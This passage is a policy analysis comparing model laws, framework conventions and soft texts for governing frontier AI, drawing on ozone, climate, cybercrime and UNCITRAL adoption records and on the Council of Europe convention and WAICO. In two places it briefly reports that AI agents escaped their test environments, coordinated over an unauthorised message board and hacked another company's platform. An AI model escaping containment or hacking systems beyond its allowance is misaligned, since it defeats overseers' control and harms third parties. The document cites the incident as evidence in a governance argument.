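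Dalton (2026), in *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, questions whether treaties could or should regulate something as potentially ubiquitous as AI. He recommends identifying the problem first and building a narrow regime around it, drawing on the theory of rational institutional design, which holds that states shape institutions to fit particular problems of cooperation. He uses armed conflict as his example and considers autonomous weapons ready for international regulation. He argues that a narrower subject may leave governments with less to bargain over and make agreement easier.

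Dalton's argument counts equally against a single treaty and a single model law on AI, but not against binding rules in general. A treaty on one well-defined danger could pass his test more easily than a long non-binding code on everything.

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national interests, political incentives and problems of timing make meaningful international governance nearly impossible to set up in advance. If he is right, model laws would not solve the problem, because a government that sees no advantage in a rule will not enact it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) points out that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate governance efforts, and predicts that coordination will probably continue mainly through loose networks, without a central text. That forecast may well be accurate, but a loose network has no obvious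 way to stop a developer that believes it is about to win a race.

### Objections to model laws

Every legislature can rewrite a model law, so the result may not be uniform. UNCITRAL cautions that the extent to which national laws follow its models on insolvency and public procurement "varies". In the valve example, who pays could depend on whether a country enacted the optional article. Companies already complain about too many overlapping texts, and Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* attributes significant compliance burdens to the number of competing soft laws.

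UNCITRAL partly addresses differences between national versions of a model law by including an article that tells courts to consider the law's international origin and the need for uniformity. A better reply to concerns about these differences is that many are harmless. Two countries can fine companies different amounts for late incident reports and still compare the reports if they define an incident the same way. Statutes can also refer to a shared technical standard. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) proposes common machine-readable descriptions of AI risk alongside national laws, but warns that standards can shut out small firms and companies from poorer countries. None of this helps much with a limit on dangerous training, because a legislature will most want to change the clause that restrains its leading developer.

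A second weakness is that a state can repeal a law it based on a model. Supporters can answer that states also withdraw from treaties, that repealing a statute usually takes a public vote, and that a state gains nothing by abandoning a shared reporting format. But they have no good answer when a state would gain by dropping a rule, and Wallach and colleagues accept this by leaving enforcement to a treaty in their plan.

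Critics can also object that model laws come mostly from private commerce, where both sides want the deal to work, and that public safety is different. UNCITRAL seems content to stay with commerce. After finishing the model law on contracting, its working group turned solely to contracts for providing data (UNCITRAL, 2026). UNCITRAL (2026) also notes the view that future work on digital platforms should avoid regulatory issues such as data privacy and consumer protection. Its model law on public procurement does deal with public law, but it governs how states buy things. Another body would probably have to draft a model law on AI safety, and some regional bodies have already drafted model laws on AI.

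Medicine offers a more relevant precedent. In 1990 drug regulators from Japan, the United States and Europe joined with their pharmaceutical industries to found what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common technical requirements for medicines. Johnson and Bowman credit it with making national regulation more efficient without weakening or strengthening national standards. Non-binding texts can therefore work in public safety, but those regulators could already keep a drug off the market, and companies wanted to avoid repeating tests for each regulator. In most countries a developer can release an AI model without permission, so a model law on AI safety would have to create such regulators before it could harmonise their work.

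## The case for a framework convention filled in later

A framework convention also starts by creating institutions, but international ones. Governments sign the treaty while they still disagree about the details, then negotiate them inside the organisation they have set up.

### How the two steps work

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas make a detailed case for governing AI through a framework convention. They propose a new worldwide treaty, separate from the Council of Europe's existing framework convention on AI and human rights.

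Most framework conventions state objectives and set broad duties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies, which are vague but binding. They also create a secretariat and a conference of the parties, a regular meeting where member states supervise the treaty and negotiate additions to it. Specific duties come later in protocols, which are separate treaties that each member may join or decline. Usually only members of the convention can join them.

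Suppose Aster, Birch and Cedar all ratify a convention that obliges them to take appropriate measures against serious harm from frontier models. Cedar rejected the 72-hour reporting rule, but it can accept this duty because it requires very little. Three years later, the conference adopts the 72-hour rule in a protocol, and Aster and Birch ratify it but Cedar does not. Cedar still has no specific duty to report incidents, and it would be hard to prove that it had broken the vague one. But its officials attend the meetings, and it can join the protocol whenever its government changes its mind.

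### Why this might suit AI

Villalobos and Maas expect that without a shared convention, AI law could split in two. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety rules light enough to protect their lead. China might gather countries that feel excluded into a rival treaty that emphasises sharing the benefits of AI. A single convention could include general commitments on both subjects and leave the disputed points to protocols. It would also assure smaller states of a place in later negotiations.

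Supporters' other main argument is that a framework convention lets governments commit themselves early and write the technical rules once they know more. Governments can most easily control a technology when it is new, but they know little about its effects then. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is much harder to change, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could fix the wrong rules for decades, because treaties are hard to amend. Under a framework convention, any country may go further than the convention requires until those rules are written.

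Villalobos and Maas concede that some governments will treat the minimum as all they need to do, and that states may ratify the convention and then refuse every protocol, leaving a treaty that looks comprehensive but requires very little. They also concede that AI may do harm sooner than climate change, or harm that is harder to repair, so a vague start may be too risky. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's point that needing a framework convention is a sign of deadlock, which suggests that the protocols will be slow too.

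### The hybrid

One proposal is a hybrid convention, wide in scope but with precise duties wherever states already agree. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent. It set detailed rules for moving waste between countries but left liability for damage to be settled in a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to enter into force.

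Villalobos and Maas suggest several ways to avoid this kind of delay:

- The convention could list the protocols that its members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.
- An international body could begin checking compliance immediately. If states will not accept that, the convention could create a basic system for the conference to develop without a new protocol.
- Members could make access to their markets, or to some of the benefits of AI, depend on compliance.

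Making market access conditional has some political support. President Macron of France said in November 2026 that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed.

The argument is weaker on whether states agree enough to write precise duties, which the hybrid depends on. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions from 2024 in which states endorsed "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view that some kinds of AI should be illegal. One prohibition they suggest would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. A government can vote for trustworthy AI without accepting a ban like that, especially now that companies sell AI agents designed to carry out long tasks on their own. The deadlines have a similar weakness, because states can meet a duty to negotiate a protocol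 without agreeing on one.

Villalobos and Maas classify framework conventions as treaties whose duties bind each member regardless of what the others do. Such duties work for incident reporting, but Aster will limit its training runs only if Birch does the same. A protocol on training would therefore need its own terms for inspection and for suspending the limit after a breach.

### Singapore's proposal

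Singapore raised the idea at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said governments must explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

Balakrishnan thinks it is too late to halt AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies. He wants shared safeguards instead, because the risks cross borders. The risks he names are loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse to make weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. He calls for rigorous testing before release, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He says every state, including those without advanced models, needs a meaningful stake in the rules. He also says a new institution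 might be necessary, and mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN's telecommunications agency as examples.

IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026) reports that he cited the agreements on climate change and the law of the sea at a separate event. These are very different models. The 1982 law of the sea convention has 320 articles and took about nine years to negotiate, while the 1992 climate convention is short and left the hardest decisions for later.

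Turkey's president also called for a common legal framework for AI in his address to the General Assembly. The United States had already stated its opposition three days before Balakrishnan's speech, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes China's position as the opposite of the US position.

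Since then, most support has been for the general idea of common rules. Terry Tamminen, who once ran California's environmental protection agency, drew on the experience of climate change in *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models among its contents. Almost all of this could go into a convention, a model law or a voluntary code. Guterres wants the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December.

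A vote two days later suggests how hard that will be. A UN committee approved a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that both the United States and the European Union had raised objections. The EU had signed a declaration in September calling for binding oversight of frontier models, so it presumably objected to this text or this forum rather than to international rules as such. Still, fewer than half of the states that took part voted for a resolution that was only about discussion.

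### Ozone and climate

Framework conventions have worked at very different speeds. The table compares the ozone and climate treaties, and adds the biodiversity convention as a check.

| Subject | Convention adopted | First protocol adopted | First protocol in force | Time from convention to protocol in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | Just under 4 years |
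| Climate | May 1992 | December 1997 | February 2005 | Nearly 13 years |
| Biodiversity | June 1992 | January 2000 | September 2003 | Just over 11 years |

The ozone convention required states to take appropriate measures and cooperate on research, but it did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added limits, requiring industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), found in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries got ten more years. The parties later tightened these limits, and in 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Even in this fast regime, some duties have yet to begin. India's freeze on hydrofluorocarbons, for example, starts in 2028 (Zaelke and Osho, 2026, *Climate action whose time is here*).

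The 1992 climate convention gave rich countries the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, with no binding limit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels, but only for industrialised countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet the target. Climate agreements therefore went from vague to strict and then partly back, so a later agreement may not be tougher than the one before it. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes the delay in cutting emissions partly to the 1992 convention's lack of concrete duties.

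Several things helped the ozone talks. Two months after governments adopted the convention, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986 as it worked on substitutes. American officials estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly fewer skin cancers, far exceeded the cost. The country would probably have gained even acting alone, so it was not in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, which made staying out expensive.

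Climate negotiators had almost none of these advantages. Fossil fuels powered whole economies, and substitutes were expensive. Much of the benefit of cutting emissions would go to other countries and later generations. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that exempted developing countries from limits, and the Kyoto Protocol exempted them a few months later.

Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI models and the chips they need come from a small number of producers, so members of an AI treaty could restrict trade with outsiders as the ozone parties did. There have also been alarming events. The Center on International Cooperation recounts how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But scientists could measure the ozone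 hole, whereas a government can dismiss an incident like this as a security failure that the company will fix.

AI looks more like climate than ozone in what governments would have to give up, and perhaps worse. DuPont could sell its customers a different chemical, but nobody has a safe substitute that does everything a frontier model does. A country might also expect a decisive military advantage from leading in AI, which it would not expect from burning more coal. The United States, which pushed for the ozone agreement, opposes global governance of AI.

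A protocol that imposes little burden might still take effect as quickly as the ozone protocol did. Incident reporting is a plausible candidate because it leaves companies free to build what they like. A limit on training would probably take as long as the climate protocol did, if it took effect at all. If governments adopted an AI convention in 2028, its first protocol would come into force at the end of 2031 on the ozone timetable and around the start of 2041 on the climate timetable.

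### Whether soft texts lead to treaties or replace them

With waits like these, starting with something non-binding has an obvious appeal. Singapore seems to agree. On 28 October 2026, a month after Balakrishnan's speech, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme in which interested countries would agree on categories of AI incident and share reports securely. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he wants to test what works and build confidence "before considering a wider framework".

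Non-binding texts have often become treaties. In 1989 two UN bodies introduced a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of listed hazardous chemicals, and governments turned it into the binding Rotterdam Convention in 1998. UNCITRAL put some of the main rules of its 1996 model law on electronic commerce into its 2005 convention. Voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents became a treaty within months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, although the disaster surely did more than the guidelines to persuade governments.

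The opposite worry is that a soft text reduces the pressure for a treaty. Ministers can announce that they have acted, and campaigners and officials move on. For example, governments failed to agree on a forest convention at the 1992 Rio summit and adopted non-binding principles instead, and there is still no global forest treaty. A weak framework convention could have the same effect, and Villalobos and Maas accept that it might crowd out better solutions.

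These histories do not settle the argument. Nearly every treaty follows some non-binding text, so a list of successes is weak evidence that such texts help produce treaties. The forest case is also weak evidence, because the states that blocked a convention in 1992 might have kept blocking it without the non-binding principles, which may have been a result of the deadlock rather than a cause.

Researchers could get better evidence by comparing subjects on which states were about equally divided at the start, some with an early soft text and some without. If soft texts help, the subjects that had one should get treaties sooner and more often, and those treaties should reuse the soft text's definitions. If soft texts displace treaties, the subjects that had one should wait longer, and negotiating records should show governments citing the existing text as a reason not to go further. Researchers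 would have to treat disasters such as Chernobyl separately, since they can produce a treaty with or without a soft text.

Kratsios's warning about drift is weak evidence that talks and declarations can harden into binding rules. The United States objects to them partly because it thinks they could lead to something binding. If they reliably reduced the pressure for a treaty, a government that opposes one ought to welcome them. But this is only one government's fear, and it may be wrong.

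Wong's pilot could test more directly whether soft texts become binding or displace treaties. If they become binding, participating governments would probably propose making the pilot's incident categories compulsory after using them for a year or two. Otherwise, they would cite the pilot as a reason not to negotiate a convention. They could make the result easier to interpret by setting a date at launch for deciding whether to turn the pilot into a treaty.

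## Which form states adopt sooner and in greater numbers

A treaty or model law on AI will only work in the countries that adopt it. AI agreements are still too few and too recent to show how long adoption takes. Commercial law has a much longer record, and UNCITRAL lists the states that have adopted each treaty and model law.

The table combines UNCITRAL's overview of 1 September 2026 with its lists for individual texts. "Signed only" means signed but not ratified. The last two columns give the number of states that had adopted each text by the end of the fifth and tenth calendar years after the year shown.

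| Text | Form | States | Signed only | Share of UN members | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitral awards (New York Convention, 1958) | Treaty | 172 | 0 | 88% | 25 | 33 |
| Sale of goods (1980) | Treaty | 97 | 2 | 50% | 6 | 27 |
| Arbitration (1985) | Model law | 93 | – | 48% | 4+ | 14+ |
| Electronic commerce (1996) | Model law | 88 | – | 46% | 19+ | 35+ |
| Cross-border insolvency (1997) | Model law | 60 | – | 31% | No count | No count |
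| Electronic signatures (2001) | Model law | 40 | – | 21% | No count | No count |
| Mediation (2002) | Model law | 33 | – | 17% | 8+ | 14+ |
| Electronic communications (2005) | Treaty | 21 | 10 | 11% | 2 | 7 |
| Carriage of goods by sea (Rotterdam Rules, 2008) | Treaty | 5 | 21 | 3% | 2 | 4 |
| Mediation settlements (Singapore Convention, 2018) | Treaty | 23 | 42 | 12% | 13 | Too early |
| Mediation (2018 revision) | Model law | 1 | – | Under 1% | 1 | Too early |

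The insolvency total is UNCITRAL's figure for the end of 2024, and the early counts for the sale of goods come from UNCITRAL's *Status of conventions and model laws* (2001). The shares exclude parties that are not UN members, such as the Holy See, and the early counts exclude countries that have since broken up, such as Yugoslavia.

A plus sign marks a minimum, because the lists often give the date of a country's latest statute instead of its first. For example, UNCITRAL dates Australia's electronic commerce law to 2011, but an older list from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, dates it to 1999.

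States do not clearly adopt either form sooner or in greater numbers. The two texts with the most members are treaties, but only five states have ratified another treaty. Since the number of adopting states varies so much within each form, comparing texts on the same subject is more useful.

### Electronic commerce

UNCITRAL's 1996 model law and its 2005 convention both stop courts from rejecting a contract or message merely because it is electronic, though the convention covers only international contracts. After five years, the model law had at least 19 adopters and the convention had two.

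Honduras and Singapore ratified the convention in mid-2010, but it needed a third party before it could enter into force. The Dominican Republic joined in August 2012, and the convention took effect in March 2013, more than seven years after its adoption.

Many countries may have stayed out of the convention because they already had similar laws. By the end of 2005, at least 30 states had passed laws based on the 1996 model law, and a treaty with similar rules offered them little more. Cost is a less likely reason, since UNCITRAL says that joining has no financial implications and that a new party doesn't need to set up a special body or file reports.

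Nevertheless, UNCITRAL now lists 26 states that have enacted the convention's main rules without joining it. More states have therefore used the treaty as a model law than have ratified it.

The convention also removes obstacles to electronic messages that arise from older treaties, as eTrade for all's *Tuvalu accedes to the UN Electronic Communications Convention* explains. Those 26 states miss this benefit because a national statute cannot settle how other countries read a treaty.

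The model law also spread quickly inside the United States. In 1999 a national body that drafts uniform state laws wrote an act influenced by the UNCITRAL text. By the end of 2001, 38 of the 50 states had passed it, and 49 have now. This is encouraging for efforts to regulate American AI developers through state legislatures, although New York, home of the RAISE Act, is the one state that has not passed the uniform act.

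### Mediation

The order is reversed for mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties to a dispute reach a settlement. In 2018 UNCITRAL completed the Singapore Convention, which requires courts in member countries to enforce mediated settlements of cross-border business disputes. It also revised its 2002 model law on mediation to include matching rules. UNCITRAL designed the two texts so that a state could adopt either or both.

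Far more jurisdictions have adopted the treaty than the revised model law. The treaty took effect in September 2020, less than two years after its adoption, and now has 23 parties. UNCITRAL lists only one jurisdiction with a law based on the revised model, the US state of Georgia.

That count is probably too low. UNCITRAL recommends the revised model law as a way to implement the convention, and some of the 23 parties may have used it without reporting it. Other countries already had a law based on the 2002 version and perhaps saw no reason to replace it. A treaty may also suit this subject better, because a company can check one list of parties instead of every country's statute to see where a settlement can be enforced.

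According to UNCITRAL's dates, 46 states signed the convention on the first day, 7 August 2019, including the United States, China and India. Seven years later, only 16 of the 46 had ratified it, and none of those three had.

### The New York Convention and the Rotterdam Rules

The New York Convention, which obliges courts to enforce the decisions of private arbitrators in other countries, shows that a treaty can eventually reach almost every country. It took effect within a year of its adoption in 1958, but the United States joined only in 1970, the United Kingdom in 1975 and China in 1987. Pakistan signed in December 1958 but did not ratify until 2005.

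After ten years, the convention had 33 parties, about a quarter of the UN's members at the time. The electronic commerce model law had 35 known adopters in 2006, but they made up less than a fifth of the members because the UN had grown much larger since the 1960s.

The convention also gives outsiders a reason to join. Many parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China and India, told the UN that they would enforce only awards made in other member countries (UNCITRAL lists these declarations by state). Arbitration awards made in a country that stays out are therefore harder to enforce abroad, and this disadvantage grows as more countries join. An electronic commerce statute creates much less pressure to adopt it, because it is useful at home whether or not other countries have one.

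The Rotterdam Rules, a treaty on shipping contracts and on who pays for lost or damaged cargo, quickly drew signatures but few ratifications. Sixteen states signed on the opening day in September 2009, and the twentieth signature came within about a month. Maritime Professional's *20th Signature on Rotterdam Rules* (2009) described the opening day as the best of any UNCITRAL convention up to then. But the treaty is still not in force, because it needs 20 ratifications, as Digitalize Trade notes, and has five. Spain ratified in 2011, and the most recent of the five, Benin, joined in 2019, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Carriage of Goods*.

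UNCITRAL marks four of its twelve conventions as not yet in force. The oldest of the four, on bills of exchange, dates from 1988.

### Why ratification stalls

Hoekstra (2021), in *Political barriers in the ratification of international commercial law conventions*, looks for the causes in domestic politics. She uses the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, a short period in which people recognise a problem, a solution is ready and the politics are favourable. Treaties on commercial law rarely get one, because voters don't notice the problem and politicians gain nothing by solving it.

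Britain, for example, still hasn't ratified the 1980 convention on the sale of goods. The official position has been that it will do so when Parliament has time. The government consulted the public twice, receiving 55 responses in 1989 and 36 in 1997. Most favoured ratification, but so few people replied that ministers had little reason to hurry.

Industry matters more when voters are indifferent. Hoekstra compares two protocols to the 2001 Cape Town Convention, which makes it easier to borrow against expensive movable equipment. Aircraft companies helped draft and supported their protocol, which by one estimate would save the industry $4 billion a year in borrowing costs. The aircraft protocol had 76 ratifications when Hoekstra wrote. Satellite companies opposed the protocol on space equipment, which had not entered into force. Both protocols are treaties under the same convention, so legal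 form cannot explain the difference in adoption.

Hoekstra identifies several other barriers:

- A state must accept the convention as a whole or reject it.
- The government that supported the negotiations may have lost office by the time the text is ready.
- States wait for each other. Denmark and Norway had prepared the legislation they needed for the Rotterdam Rules but were holding back until others ratified.
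- Some treaties require large changes to domestic law, which was one problem for a 2001 convention on companies' rights to collect payments.

A model law avoids the first barrier and reduces the waiting, but it does nothing about indifferent politicians or hostile companies.

Hoekstra also finds that commercial treaties tend to end up with either at least 90 parties or fewer than 20. She suggests that states are more willing to join once their trading partners have. Some treaties fall in between, though, including the electronic communications and Singapore conventions, which now have 21 and 23 parties, and an earlier shipping treaty, the Hamburg Rules, for which Hoekstra counts 35.

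She notes that the United States often helps draft these treaties without ratifying them. According to UNCITRAL's current overview, the United States has ratified three of the twelve conventions and signed another seven without ratifying them. American support in a negotiation is therefore a poor guide to whether the United States will join.

### What the totals hide

A state can appear on a list of model law enactments without having adopted the full model. UNCITRAL counts laws "based on or influenced by" a model and warns that its list is only indicative. The 88 states counted for electronic commerce include the United Kingdom because of laws in places such as Bermuda and Jersey, although the list has no entry for the United Kingdom itself. Some listed countries left out the model's provisions on electronic signatures. The mediation list includes a law that Honduras passed in 2000, two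 years before the model law existed. The early counts in the table exclude that law.

The overview also puts a mark in the 2018 revision's column for states that enacted only the 2002 mediation text, with a footnote explaining that some states used an earlier version. A reader who missed the footnote would count more than 30 adoptions of the revision instead of one.

The biggest distortion comes from the Organisation for the Harmonisation of Business Law in Africa (OHADA, from its French initials), whose uniform acts automatically become law in all 17 member states. Its 2017 mediation act therefore accounts for more than half of the 33 states on UNCITRAL's mediation list. OHADA gets this power from its founding treaty, so the model law's apparent success is partly due to a treaty.

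Counting adoptions by country can also make a model law look less successful than it is. Electronic commerce laws based on the UNCITRAL text exist in 171 jurisdictions across 88 countries, but the 49 American states and every Canadian province and territory together count as only two of those countries.

Ratifications are easier to count, but their effect also varies. Georgia, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan apply the Singapore Convention only if the parties to a settlement have agreed to use it. Russia limits the electronic communications convention in the same way. These treaties may therefore never affect a company that does business in those countries.

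The hardest problem in comparing adoption counts is that drafters choose the form to suit the subject. UNCITRAL (1985) chose a model law for arbitration because it gave states flexibility in writing their own laws. Countries could run arbitrations differently at home as long as they enforced each other's awards, which the New York Convention already covered. The gap between the convention's 172 states and the model law's 93 therefore partly reflects their different tasks. It doesn't show that arbitration procedure would have spread faster as a treaty, or that a model law on enforcing awards would have stopped at 93.

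Even the matched pairs don't isolate the effect of legal form. The electronic commerce model law came out nine years before the convention, and states could use the earlier version of the mediation law instead of the revised one.

### Cybercrime

Criminal law is closer to AI safety than commercial law is, because it deals with harm to the public and governments are reluctant to share control of it. In November 2001 the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation that works on human rights and law, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature. The convention defines offences such as breaking into computer systems. It also requires its members to give their police certain powers over electronic evidence and to help with each other's investigations.

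Countries outside the Council of Europe can join the convention by invitation, and the United States ratified it in 2006. The convention had about 20 parties after five years and a little over 30 after ten, close to the New York Convention's pace. It now has more than 70.

Many countries that have not joined the convention have used it as a model for their own laws. The Council of Europe counts well over 100 countries that have drawn on it, including those that have joined. "Drawn on" is a vague criterion, and the Council has an interest in reporting a large number, but the pattern matches that of the 26 states that borrowed from the electronic communications convention without joining it.

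The Commonwealth almost immediately produced a model law that closely follows the Budapest Convention, the 2002 Model Law on Computer and Computer Related Crime, in a form that suits countries with English-style legal systems. There seems to be no list of its enactments as detailed as UNCITRAL's, so the number of countries that adopted it can't be fairly compared with the number that joined the treaty. Several Commonwealth countries, including Ghana, Mauritius and Sri Lanka, later joined the Budapest Convention. Having similar laws at home may have made that easier, though they could also have joined for unrelated reasons.

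Copying the convention's offences into national law is useful even for a country that doesn't join. Countries usually extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both places, so shared definitions remove one obstacle. But a country that only copies the text has no right under the convention to other countries' help and is outside the convention's 24-hour network of police contacts.

Some governments never accepted the Budapest Convention. Russia objected to a clause that can let police obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, and it pressed for a UN treaty instead. The UN General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, though the United States did not. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to enter into force, and none of the treaties in the table above had that many after ten years.

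The cybercrime case suggests that governments need not always choose between a model law and a binding treaty at the start. A group of willing states can agree on a treaty, and others can copy its rules into national law until they are ready to be bound by it. This works best if the drafters word the rules for companies or individuals so that a legislature can put them directly into a statute.

### What the figures suggest for AI

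The most useful figure for planning is the number of states that have adopted a text after five years. The highest in the table is 25, for a treaty, followed by at least 19, for a model law. If governments finished a text on AI safety in 2028 and states adopted it as quickly as these two, roughly 20 to 25 would have done so by the end of 2033. No treaty or model law in the table achieved worldwide coverage within five years.

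For frontier AI, the total matters less than whether it includes the United States and China. Their record with the same texts is mixed.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| New York Convention (1958) | Joined in 1970 | Joined in 1987 |
| Sale of goods treaty (1980) | Ratified in 1986 | Ratified in 1986 |
| Arbitration model law (1985) | Eight states, from 1988 | Hong Kong and Macao only |
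| Electronic commerce model law (1996) | 49 states, from 1999 | 2004 (Hong Kong in 2000) |
| Electronic communications treaty (2005) | Not signed | Signed only |
| Rotterdam Rules (2008) | Signed only | Not signed |
| Singapore Convention (2018) | Signed only | Signed only |

The United States and China ratified the treaty on the sale of goods on the same day in December 1986, but China has not ratified an UNCITRAL treaty since. Both countries brought the model law on electronic commerce into their legal systems within eight years, which is the best argument in these records for using a model law when both countries' participation matters. However, that model law made business easier, and neither government had to restrain its own companies to adopt it.

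This is the main reason to be cautious about applying any of these figures to AI. A common format for incident reports might spread similarly. But a limit on training would put each government in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and none of the commercial texts in the table involved that dilemma.

AI also draws far more public attention than the treaties Hoekstra studied, which stalled largely for lack of it. She points out that sudden events such as a nuclear disaster can open a policy window, and that commercial law almost never has such events. A serious AI accident might bring in more states within a year than the New York Convention gained in five. Public attention also gives companies a stronger reason to lobby, and the aircraft and satellite protocols suggest that the companies' position could matter more than the legal form. AI developers would probably welcome rules that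 spare them repeated tests, and resist rules that make them pay for accidents.

The evidence favours acting early with either form. Hoekstra argues that a convention does better where countries have little law of their own to change. She cites the 1929 Warsaw Convention on air travel, which governments could accept easily because commercial flight was new. The United Nations (1996) similarly described the electronic commerce model law as a chance to prevent conflicting rules in a field that had no legislation. That advantage is already shrinking for AI, because the European Union, California and New York have passed laws of their own. If an international text arrives in 2030, its supporters will have to persuade more legislatures to change rules that their officials and companies have learned to follow.

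## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have written two treaties on AI, but neither limits what a frontier developer may build. Governments have made their most specific promises about frontier models in non-binding texts, most of them from autumn 2026.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which also produced the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, began work on an AI treaty in 2019 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe says its 46 member states drafted the text with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States and Japan; China did not take part.

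By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The states are 15 of the Council's 19 members outside the EU, plus the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force, although some websites describe it as in force. It takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. The EU has ratified but is not a Council member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members. The Budapest Convention had the same threshold and entered into force about two years and seven months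 after opening for signature. The AI convention will take longer unless the remaining four ratifications come by about the end of 2026.

Under the convention text in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), each party must adopt or maintain measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures should, "where appropriate", require testing before a system is first used. Each party must also consider whether to ban some uses of AI. Within two years of joining, it must report to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the convention is high on obligation but low on precision and delegation, like the 1985 ozone convention.

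The rules for private companies are looser than those for governments. Each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change this choice at any time. Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the principles through its existing AI Act, so its ratification probably gave companies in Europe few new duties.

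A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regretted that the draft treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted member states to correct this when they ratified it. Nick Reiners, an analyst quoted in Computer Weekly, thinks the opt-in approach means the treaty is not especially binding.

The exemptions matter even more for AI safety. The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption".

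The convention also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the danger that worries advocates of a safety treaty arises at this stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company. Lawyers could have argued either way about whether the convention would have covered those tests.

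### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The second treaty creates an organisation and requires little else of its members. China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. At least 37 states have signed the founding agreement. Twenty-nine signed on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

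*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that, besides China, 12 of the organization's founders are in Asia and 10 are in Africa. The others include Brazil, Cuba, Russia and Serbia. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU's members are not founders.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. WAICO's functions include matching supply and demand for AI among its members, helping countries build expertise, encouraging open-source development, and aligning governance rules and technical standards. Members must pay an annual contribution, on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and give at least a year's notice before leaving. Magliveras describes no obligation for members to test models, report incidents or restrain companies.

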